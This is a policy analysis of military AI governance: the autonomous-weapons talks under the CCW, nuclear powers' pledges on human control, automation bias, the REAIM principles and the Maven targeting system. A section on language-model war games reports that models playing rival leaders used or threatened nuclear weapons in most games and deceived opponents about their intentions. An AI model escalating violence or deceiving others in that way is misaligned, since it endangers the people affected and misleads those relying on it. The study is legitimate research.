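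Türkiye's statement indicates how loosely some governments will read the 2026 text. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that human control creates no new legal standard and does not mean constant, direct control in every phase of an attack. It also reads paragraph 36(d) as permitting autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". In its view, even provisions phrased as "must" apply to each state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations. Russia went further a few days later and said that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves.

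### One munition, two target profiles

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition that attacks radar emitters, such as the Israeli-made Harpy, towards an area where it expects enemy air defences. The munition scans for signals that match its library of military radars and selects a radar to attack. Nobody on the ground chooses the radar or approves the strike.

The munition identifies, selects and engages its target without an operator, and its explosion can kill the radar's crew, so it meets the definition even though its designers meant it to destroy equipment. If the army had already found one battery and programmed the munition to attack only that, the exception for a specific group of targets might apply.

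The draft would not ban the munition. Military radars are military objectives by nature, and their signals are fairly distinctive, so the commander can reasonably judge what the munition will hit. A particular attack could still be unlawful, for example if the enemy had parked the radar beside a hospital, or if the search area included a civilian airport whose radar the munition could not reliably tell from a military one. The commander would then have to shrink the area, shorten the flight or change the signal library. If none of this made the effects predictable enough, paragraph 32 would prohibit the attack.

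Now suppose that engineers replace the radio receiver with a camera and software that recognises people carrying rifles. An outside observer might not notice the difference, since much of it is in the software. The legal assessment becomes much harder, because the camera may pick up a surrendering soldier, a wounded fighter with a weapon still slung over a shoulder, a farmer with a hunting rifle or a police officer. The law protects most of these people, and their status depends on behaviour and context that a target profile captures poorly.

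| Question | Set to attack radar emitters | Set to recognise people |
|---|---|---|
| Does it meet the definition? | Yes, unless personnel have already chosen the specific targets | Yes, with the same possible exception |
| Does the draft ban it in all circumstances? | No | No |
| When would the draft ban an attack? | When the commander cannot anticipate and limit the effects, for example near civilian radars | Under the same test, which the attack would fail in most places where civilians live |
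| What would the ICRC's additions change? | Little: the target is military by nature | They would ban it everywhere |

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which the second version of the weapon would not carry a significant risk of violations, including breaches of the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It also fears that police forces or armed groups would acquire such weapons. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom objected in 2024 that a ban on targeting people would also rule out some lawful attacks. The agreed September draft contains no such ban, so a commander could still argue that a particular attack is lawful. The ICRC's additions include one, which would rule out that argument and put any state that fielded the second version plainly in breach.

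### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group sent its report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November and ran past its deadline into the early hours of 21 November. The Group had recommended that the conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how to continue. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the talks' progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

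The conference gave the Group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft, by consensus, an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The Group will meet in March 2027 and again in August and September. States put off deciding the instrument's legal status. Once the Group finishes drafting, it is to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, JURIST reported.

The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the verb "negotiate" and that delegates settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Thöni expects the process to work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it leaves open to regulation.

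The new mandate improves on the old one. From 2024 to 2026 the Group could only formulate elements of a possible instrument, and now it is to write the instrument itself. But any state can still block the result, and a state that opposes a treaty can take part in two years of drafting and then insist on the non-binding option. Switzerland called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Both descriptions seem fair.

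### What the main players wanted

The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding text, but it got a shorter process that could still produce one.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia had set out its position at a preparatory meeting in September. Its delegate welcomed the Group's report, called the CCW the best place to discuss autonomous weapons, and warned that moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. But Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war and wanted the Group to "remain a forum for discussions". At the conference itself, Russia also raised procedural objections.

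China's position is less clear. At the September meeting it supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. In a 2022 working paper it had proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. A weapon would count as unacceptable only if it were lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An army would have little reason to want such a weapon, so China could accept a binding ban on it without giving up much.

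Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee that dealt with autonomous weapons, described the Group's report as a solid foundation for future work within the CCW.

Britain, France and Germany were closer to the middle. In September Britain asked for a new mandate that could win broad support and preserve the consensus just reached. France reminded delegates that the elements were "not a treaty" but considered them good enough to build on. In 2022 Germany, France and five other European states had proposed banning autonomous weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulating the others. All three governments seem to prefer an agreement that includes the major military powers to a stricter one without them.

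Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol within a year. Austria had told the September meeting that the agreed elements were well below its expectations, because a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. It argued that another mandate only to deliberate would settle none of the outstanding issues. The ICRC also wanted treaty negotiations in 2027, with its two additions in the text. After the conference it regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

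Türkiye stated the opposite view most directly, saying that the Group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. Hours later it joined the September consensus, so a government can evidently accept the whole draft and still oppose the treaty that others hope to base on it.

### How many states support a treaty?

Campaigners and diplomats cite several counts of state support, which measure different things. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), by August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text. This is the strictest count because it refers to a particular draft.

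The figure of 98 states comes from the same coalition, which published it halfway through the Review Conference under the title *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. A state open to negotiations may still reject the resulting treaty, so 98 is better read as an upper estimate of firm support. The coalition is also a campaign that wants the number to be high, though it has followed these talks closely for years.

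In October 2026, 163 states backed the resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee. Voting for such a resolution does not commit a government to a treaty. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions while opposing a binding instrument, then voted against the 2025 resolution. The 2026 vote count was also no higher than in 2023, when the committee's resolution received 164 votes. The resolutions received 161 votes in 2024 and 156 in 2025.

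The figure of 163 is from the committee's vote only. The full General Assembly holds the final vote, usually in December, and its totals can differ because some delegations are absent or change their minds. In 2023, for example, the total fell from 164 votes in the committee to 152 in the plenary.

### Should the talks leave the CCW?

Supporters of a treaty could take the subject to the General Assembly, which can open negotiations by majority vote. The 98 states in favor are about half of the UN's membership, and abstentions do not count, so they could probably win if all of them stayed committed. In the 1990s, supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines took their negotiations outside the CCW and concluded a treaty without the largest military powers.

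The best argument for moving the talks out of the CCW is its record. After 13 years its members have agreed on a definition and a set of rules that largely restate existing law, while stricter provisions that many states supported have disappeared from the draft. A few governments can continue to block such provisions as long as consensus applies. Majority voting would let the others restore the ban on targeting people. A new treaty could also cover policing and border control, which the CCW, as a convention on armed conflict, is badly suited to regulate. The more than 60 UN members outside the CCW would be able to participate fully in the negotiations.

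The drawback is that the major military powers could refuse to join. Without the United States and Russia, and perhaps China, the treaty would not limit some of the armed forces best able to build autonomous weapons. Countries that feel threatened by those forces might then stay out too. In Geneva these powers at least have to explain their positions to military and legal experts from other countries, and they have accepted a definition they may find awkward to abandon. The CCW has also produced binding rules before, including a 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons.

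Keeping the major powers in the talks is useful only if they might eventually accept a limit they don't already observe, and so far there is little evidence that they would. Russia sees no need for new restrictions, and the United States wants a non-binding text. They gave up little in September 2026, since the terms they accepted leave each state to judge whether its own weapons comply.

The choice of forum may depend on what a treaty is for. Common standards for testing, legal review and human control work best if the main producers apply them, so the CCW is the better place to write them. A ban on weapons that target people could be worth having even without the major powers, because it would bind the states that join and might make such weapons harder to sell or to defend in public. Supporters could let the Group work through 2027 while preparing a majority vote in New York. The prospect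 of that vote would also give reluctant states a reason to offer more in Geneva, if they would rather shape a treaty than ignore it.

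## Human control of nuclear weapons: pledges by the nuclear powers

The major powers have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones. The United States, Britain and France made this promise in 2022, and China and the United States agreed to a narrower statement in November 2024. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi reached a wider but vaguer understanding in Shenzhen. All of these are political commitments about the governments' own conduct, and none is legally binding. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have joined none of them.

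A pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control requires little of governments, since none is known to want a computer to order a nuclear strike. It is harder to say how much control a person has over that decision when software has shaped most of what they know.

### From warning to launch

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* distinguishes command decisions from the sensors, computers and communications that serve them. It forecasts that AI will enter those systems over the next decade and play a larger part in supporting the decisions. The American procedure for making these decisions is the best documented and has roughly four stages.

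AI could help warn of a missile attack. Infrared satellites can detect the heat of a missile's engine within about a minute of launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. Machine learning could help distinguish a launch from a fire or reflected sunlight. It could also search satellite images for earlier signs, such as mobile launchers leaving their garages.

Officers then assess whether the signals show a real attack, how large it is and where it is heading. They look for agreement between satellites and radars, because the two rarely fail in the same way. A model could combine data from both into a single estimate, which would save time but might hide a disagreement that an officer would want to see.

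In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Senior officers explain the options on a conference call. Software could draft those options, predict the enemy's response or summarise incoming reports. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

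Finally, the president confirms his identity with a code, and a military headquarters sends a short encrypted order to the crews, who check it before they launch. AI could route the message around damaged links or help detect a forgery. In principle it could also send the order itself, which is what most people have in mind when they call for a ban.

Some of these uses are much less worrying than others. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and suggests that AI could even strengthen human oversight. It recommends that states set their own limits, partly because agreements on nuclear uses of AI would be hard to verify.

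### The commitment of 2022

In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep "human control and involvement" in every action that is "critical to informing and executing" a government's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

The word "informing" makes this the broadest of the nuclear pledges, because it extends human control beyond the launch order to the warning and assessment that precede it. An error at those stages could mislead a president who is otherwise free to choose. But the three governments did not say which actions are "critical", and they did not exclude AI from any stage. An early-warning centre could use a model to classify radar tracks and still comply, as long as an officer was involved. The text does not provide for reporting or inspection, and each government judges its own compliance.

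The United States tried to get other countries to make the same commitment. It included nearly the same sentence in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, but left it out of the final version that November. States that endorse the Declaration therefore promise nothing specific about nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to match the three Western powers' commitment (OODA Loop, *US Official Urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*, 2024). An article in War on the Rocks expressed hope that the 2022 text could become a commitment by all five permanent members of the Security Council.

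Domestic law could make the American pledge more durable. Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The provision carries no penalty and mainly concerns how orders are carried out. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025) published an essay recommending that federal law codify human oversight of nuclear decisions.

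### Biden and Xi in Lima, 2024

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this point in their published accounts. The presidents also agreed that military AI called for prudence and responsibility, a principle that sets no limit.

The statement was an advance because China had not signed the 2022 text. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of unofficial discussions between American and Chinese experts, convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University, laid the groundwork for it. In *Steps toward AI governance*, Sisson, one of the American participants, argues that the two governments, as leaders in AI, have a special responsibility to keep its military uses from harming civilians.

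The Lima statement is narrower than the 2022 one. It covers "the decision to use" nuclear weapons but does not mention the information on which a leader decides. If a warning system wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles, and a president believed it and ordered a nuclear strike in response, a human would have controlled the decision and nobody would have broken the Lima promise. Under the 2022 wording, one could at least ask whether a human had been properly involved in assessing the warning.

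In *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip*, the Center for AI Policy pointed out that a formal agreement would need to define autonomy and would ideally include every nuclear state. It still expected such an agreement to be far easier to reach than one on conventional autonomous weapons, where automation can give a decisive advantage. That seems right for the launch order but less obviously so for early warning, where every nuclear power would like faster assessments because they give leaders more time to think.

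### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After the September meeting in Washington, CBS News reported that they had agreed to open a channel between their governments on AI safety (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*). They reached the understanding on military decisions at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The fullest American account is from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. He referred to AI as "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous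 for major military actions". Later in the interview he described the agreement as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Bessent's first version covers every military decision, down to a drone's choice of target. The others cover only major actions or operations, so a general who approved a week-long air campaign might satisfy them even if software then picked each target. Being "involved" is also a weaker requirement than the "control" promised in Lima, especially in a sentence that describes the machine as making the decisions.

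The Chinese report says less about AI and is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report does not mention military operations or nuclear weapons in this connection. It presents human control as Xi's proposal, although elsewhere it records that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relations. The report therefore shows China endorsing human control of AI in general, but it does not confirm the military agreement that Bessent described.

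Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed how to define them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On the same day, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Nine days later, Udinmwen wrote that neither side had explained how the understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

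According to the American account, the Shenzhen understanding covers major military decisions in general. That would include a nuclear launch, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentioned nuclear weapons, so the Lima statement remains the clearer commitment on them.

| | 2022 commitment | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it | United States, Britain, France | United States, China | United States, China |
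| Form | Joint paper for a treaty review conference | Statement by two presidents | Bessent's description; Xinhua reports a more general remark by Xi |
| What humans must do | Keep "control and involvement" | Keep "control" | Be "involved" |
| Names nuclear weapons? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reaches warning and assessment? | Yes, for "critical" actions | No | Unclear |
| Reaches other military uses? | No | Only a call for prudence | Yes, at least for major operations |
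| Legally binding? | No | No | No |

### Russia's position

Russia has given no pledge like those of the other four powers. Under its published nuclear doctrine, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons, which is compatible with human control but is not a pledge about AI.

President Putin was also in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to a joint statement with Trump and Xi, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the dialogue has no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

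The gap matters because of two Russian systems. One is Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Once the leadership activated it in a crisis, it would check for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it found both, the authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a bunker. Soviet designers considered and rejected a version without the officers. Perimeter contained no AI in the modern sense, but it shows how a state afraid of losing its leaders might be tempted to automate retaliation.

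The second is Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. A president could decide to launch it and still leave software to navigate for days, and perhaps to respond to obstacles. None of the pledges clearly covers what a nuclear weapon does between launch and detonation. The War on the Rocks article proposed that the nuclear powers also discuss the risks of putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

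The new dialogue would be an obvious place to raise both subjects, especially now that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, has expired. China has always refused three-way talks on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller. That objection would not apply to a promise of human control, which would not require China to give up any warheads.

### The vote in the General Assembly

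States without nuclear weapons have tried to broaden the discussion at the UN. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications systems.

The United States and Russia both voted against the resolution. The United States is unlikely to have objected to human control itself, since it endorsed that in 2022 and again in Lima. The resolution's scope may be a better explanation. The resolution covers the whole command system, including the early-warning and communications networks that nuclear powers are modernising and prefer not to discuss with outsiders. A pledge that covers only the launch decision leaves them free to automate much of the rest of that system.

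Su and Chernavski (2025) had argued for such a widening earlier that year in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. They found no governance framework dedicated to AI and nuclear weapons, and thought that general initiatives on military AI would be difficult to apply. They wanted states to go beyond the "human in the loop" formula and draw red lines for how far, and in what form, AI may be integrated into nuclear and related systems.

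### What a person can decide in minutes

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He did not know this for certain, but he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The Brookings article uses Cold War cases to explore what might have happened if AI had existed then and leaders had trusted it with the launch decision.

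Some arithmetic shows why Petrov's scepticism made sense. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, false alarms are about 100 times as common as attacks. An alarm then has only about a 1 percent chance of being real, even though the system is right on 99.99 percent of days. If a severe crisis raised the daily chance of attack to one in 1,000, the same alarm would be about 91 percent likely to be real.

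These figures are invented, but the point holds for any detector of very rare events. A human adds value by using information the detector lacks, such as the state of relations between the two countries or how a rival would plausibly begin a war. A leader who simply accepts the machine's estimate adds nothing to it. If a single model has already combined the satellite and radar data, and perhaps the political intelligence too, the leader may also have no independent evidence for checking the estimate.

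Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more.

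This suggests that training can help, though a brief introduction to a system may be worse than none. The participants were members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey, and were not responsible for millions of lives. An experienced officer might be more careful, or less willing to overrule a system because the consequences of ignoring a real attack are so severe.

In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had little time, accepted the classification and fired, killing the jet's two crew members. A human made that decision. A human would also make the decision in a nuclear launch after a false warning, so the launch would meet the wording agreed in Lima.

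Human control still has value when the deadline is short. Petrov also had only minutes, and a person who can refuse is a safeguard that a fully automatic system lacks. AI might even give leaders more time if it detected an attack sooner or exposed a faulty sensor. Whether it does depends on how militaries design the system and train its users, and the pledges cover neither.

### Language models in simulated crises

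Language models could influence a nuclear decision well before any missile launch, by advising on how to handle a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as the leaders of rival nuclear states. He describes the setting in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) as two fictional countries with roughly Cold War capabilities.

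The 21 games ran for 329 turns in total, according to Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026). The crises involved border disputes, scarce resources and threats to a regime's survival. On each turn, a model's options ranged from surrender and diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. The models also wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, so Payne could compare what they planned with what they told their opponents.

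Tech Newsday reports that at least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, which would be 20 of the 21. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same figure for threats of nuclear strikes. The difference is large, but Payne's summary, which Belshaw quotes in *It's so over*, supports the more alarming reading, saying that almost all games saw tactical weapons used and three quarters reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Payne noticed little sense of horror at the prospect. The models also tried to deceive each other by signalling intentions they did not mean to follow.

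The experiment is good evidence that these models did not treat nuclear weapons as taboo in this game, but much weaker evidence about a real crisis. Twenty-one games among three models is a small sample, and newer models have since replaced all three. The models may have played to win because nobody could die in the game, and listing nuclear strikes on the ladder of available moves may have encouraged their use. The experiment also had no human players for comparison.

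In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) ran a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national-security experts, then had language models simulate the same teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed on overall approach but differed significantly in particular actions. A model can thus sound like a competent adviser and still recommend steps that experienced people would not take.

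Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but added that militaries already use such models to support decisions (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise argues that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation and risk. If they are right, the existing pledges address the least likely danger. A president could keep those pledges by making the final decision personally, even after spending three days reading a model's advice that the other side was bluffing.

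A red line could also cover the steps before a launch decision, as Su and Chernavski suggest. Nuclear powers might agree, for example, that no AI system will be the only source of an attack warning, or that leaders will always see the satellite and radar evidence separately. They might also bar language models from recommending a nuclear strike. Rivals would find it very hard to check compliance, because these rules would apply inside some of the most secret systems that governments own. States could still adopt the rules for their own protection, because a false warning endangers the country that acts on it as well as the one it attacks.

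## Voluntary principles for military AI

Since 2023, governments have endorsed several texts on the use of AI in their own armed forces. The main ones come from the REAIM summits, the United States and the UN General Assembly. They cover weapons as well as intelligence analysis, planning, logistics and targeting, including the decision-support software that the Geneva talks leave out. None of them is legally binding or bans a particular use.

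### From The Hague to A Coruña

The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023. More than 50 countries endorsed its Call to Action, which urged governments to prioritize the responsible development and use of military AI. The United States and China were among them, according to Harjani and Liu (2026) in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*. China has not endorsed a REAIM text since.

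The United States launched its Political Declaration at the same summit. Few states joined at first, and Palayer and Bruun report that the United States dropped the nuclear clause to attract more, since some governments thought the clause would legitimise nuclear weapons. In March 2024 the endorsing states set up three working groups. One covers testing, clearly defined uses and the human ability to override a system. Another covers training and documentation that auditors can check, and the third covers legal reviews, oversight by senior officials and unintended bias.

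REAIM's *Blueprint for Action* (2024), adopted at the Seoul summit in September 2024, was more specific about what counts as military AI and listed decision support, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. China, India and Israel took part in the summit but did not adopt the text. The hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its text at the summit, according to the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). The list of endorsing countries in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) later reached 45. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on it.

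| Text | Main commitments | Support | Notable absences or opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | Give priority to responsible development and use | More than 50 countries | Russia |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | Ten principles, including testing, training, legal review and senior oversight | 58 states by the end of 2024 | China, Russia |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Appropriate human involvement, accountability, and outputs that people can understand and trace | 63 countries | China, India, Israel, Russia |
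| General Assembly resolution, 2024 | Continue discussions; the Secretary-General to report on states' views | 159 votes to 2 | North Korea and Russia voted against |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva | 167 votes to 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | Put the earlier principles into practice through training, testing, audit trails and clear chains of command | 45 countries | China, India, Israel, Russia, United States |

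### What the A Coruña text asks of an army

The A Coruña text, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), has 28 numbered paragraphs, some of which only give background. Reuters counted 20 principles in it. An army that followed all of it would train operators before they used a system in the field, test each system for defined uses, and keep audit trails from design to retirement. It would probably also have a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". Governments would tell each other about their policies, consider crisis hotlines, and anticipate that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence could arrive faster than methods for checking it.

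The wording commits endorsers to less than this list suggests. They "invite all stakeholders, as applicable", including companies and universities, to take these steps, which is weaker than promising to take them. The text is firm about complying with international law and conducting legal reviews, which states are already obliged to do, and direct about training and audit trails. Most of the other provisions are softer, saying that states should "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command.

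The 2023 summit created an independent commission of experts, which made five core recommendations. Harjani and Liu found that the later summit took up only two of them. It left out a permanent dialogue, a network of experts and a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Of the five, only the nuclear agreement would have been a true red line.

UN representatives at the summit also approved a list of voluntary measures for companies that supply military AI, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*. Such measures would not cover governments' own conduct.

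### Why fewer states signed

Some of the fall was due to timing, since ten countries added their names after the summit. But that brought the total only to 45, still well below the 63 that adopted the Seoul text. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries wary of signing joint agreements. Harjani and Liu add that the organisers had postponed the summit from 2025 and lost momentum.

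The document's content may also have mattered. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even without a legal obligation. That would be a bad sign for red lines, which have to be more exact than anything in the A Coruña document. But this effect is hard to separate from the politics, because the United States had changed its president and its policy since Seoul.

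Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". In game theory, this would mean that two rival states both refuse to limit their military AI, although both would prefer mutual limits to none. Each state does best if it alone is free of limits and worst if it alone is limited, so refusing is better for it whatever its rival does.

The argument applies well to limits that would weaken an army in battle, such as a ban on a useful weapon, but less well to most of the A Coruña text. Testing targeting software and training the people who use it usually makes an army more capable, whatever its rival does, so it gains little by refusing. Brekelmans himself argued that rapid progress in Russia and China made it urgent both to develop military AI and to use it responsibly, and the Netherlands endorsed the text.

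The endorsements don't show whether fear of a less scrupulous enemy was decisive. If it was, Russia's neighbours should have been the most reluctant. Poland and the three Baltic states are missing from the Spanish list, but Finland, Norway and Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, are on it. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) considers the dilemma important, but also says there is little doubt that the American and Chinese refusals made others hesitate. Brekelmans's argument also can't explain why the United States endorsed the earlier texts, when it already had the same rivals.

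### The UN resolutions and the Geneva exchanges

South Korea and the Netherlands, the founders of REAIM, raised military AI at the UN General Assembly in 2024. Russia voted against their first resolution, complaining that its terms were unclear and that it reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states. Russia also feared that a second process would fragment the work on autonomous weapons.

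The resolution led to a report by Secretary-General António Guterres in June 2025. Only 31 states submitted views, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons a year earlier, which suggests that many governments had no developed position on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. Guterres recommended a dedicated UN process open to all states. In December 2025 the Assembly passed a resolution to hold informal exchanges. The United States had supported the earlier resolution but opposed this one. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes its delegation as calling global governance of military AI an "unwelcome and unhelpful path". China neither voted against the resolution nor abstained.

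The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) noted that they were the most formal UN process on military AI so far, despite being labelled informal. The exchanges were required to produce only a factual summary.

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants in the UN discussions considered options that went well beyond the REAIM texts, including a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on neither, but largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. The United States did not attend, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. In its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Privacy International reminded governments that human rights law applies in war as well as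 peace, and called for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

India told the meeting that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. India has not endorsed the A Coruña text, which makes the same point, so the lists of endorsers may understate how many governments accept the basic principles.

The Korean-Dutch resolution passed for a third year in autumn 2026, according to the South Korean government's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The notice lists a "structured dialogue" among its subjects, so a more regular forum may follow. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), there is a chance to bring the scattered initiatives together in one place, but the great powers' reluctance will probably make that difficult.

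### Turning a principle into a red line

Maven, an example of a decision-support system, began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to recognise objects in drone video. In the current version, Palantir's software combines satellite images, video and other intelligence, then displays possible targets to military staff. An officer decides whether to attack. Mistakes can happen when the intelligence is old, a model misidentifies a building, or the officer has too little time to check.

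Paragraph 12 of the REAIM text says that such systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement" and that the degree of human involvement should be "appropriate". The appropriate degree depends on the operation, the technology, the operators' training and fatigue, and the risks and benefits.

A prohibition on the same subject might read as follows. *No party shall attack a target that an AI system has proposed unless a named officer has first confirmed that it is a military objective, using evidence that the system did not produce, and has recorded that evidence.*

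Suppose a staff officer approves a list of 50 targets in ten minutes. Under paragraph 12, the army could say that its software had supported the officer's judgement and that the pace was appropriate in the circumstances. The prohibition would make each of the 50 attacks a breach unless the records existed, so an investigator could ask for those records without having to assess the officer's state of mind.

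Complying with the prohibition would also take staff and time. At half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets in a day would take 500 hours of work, or about 42 officers on 12-hour shifts. A large military could supply the officers, but it might not have half an hour when a mobile missile launcher was about to fire or drive away. The rule would then forbid an attack that the law now permits. Negotiators would probably want an exception for urgent threats, but a commander in the middle of an air campaign could describe many targets as urgent.

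The drafters would also have to define when a system has "proposed" a target. If analysts found the targets and software only ranked them, the rule might not apply, even though the ranking could decide which buildings were hit first. Each gap the drafters closed would make the rule intrude more on ordinary military work, and fewer states would probably accept it.

An officer could also produce the required record and still defer to the machine. The Conversation warns that as people become familiar with a system, they may pay less attention and eventually just approve what it recommends. Horowitz and Kahn's survey cannot test this because it did not follow anyone through months of routine use.

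### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their air war on Iran on 28 February 2026, 23 days after the A Coruña summit closed. Klare describes how US forces used Maven to help identify targets. A strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed about 120 children. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by 26 November.

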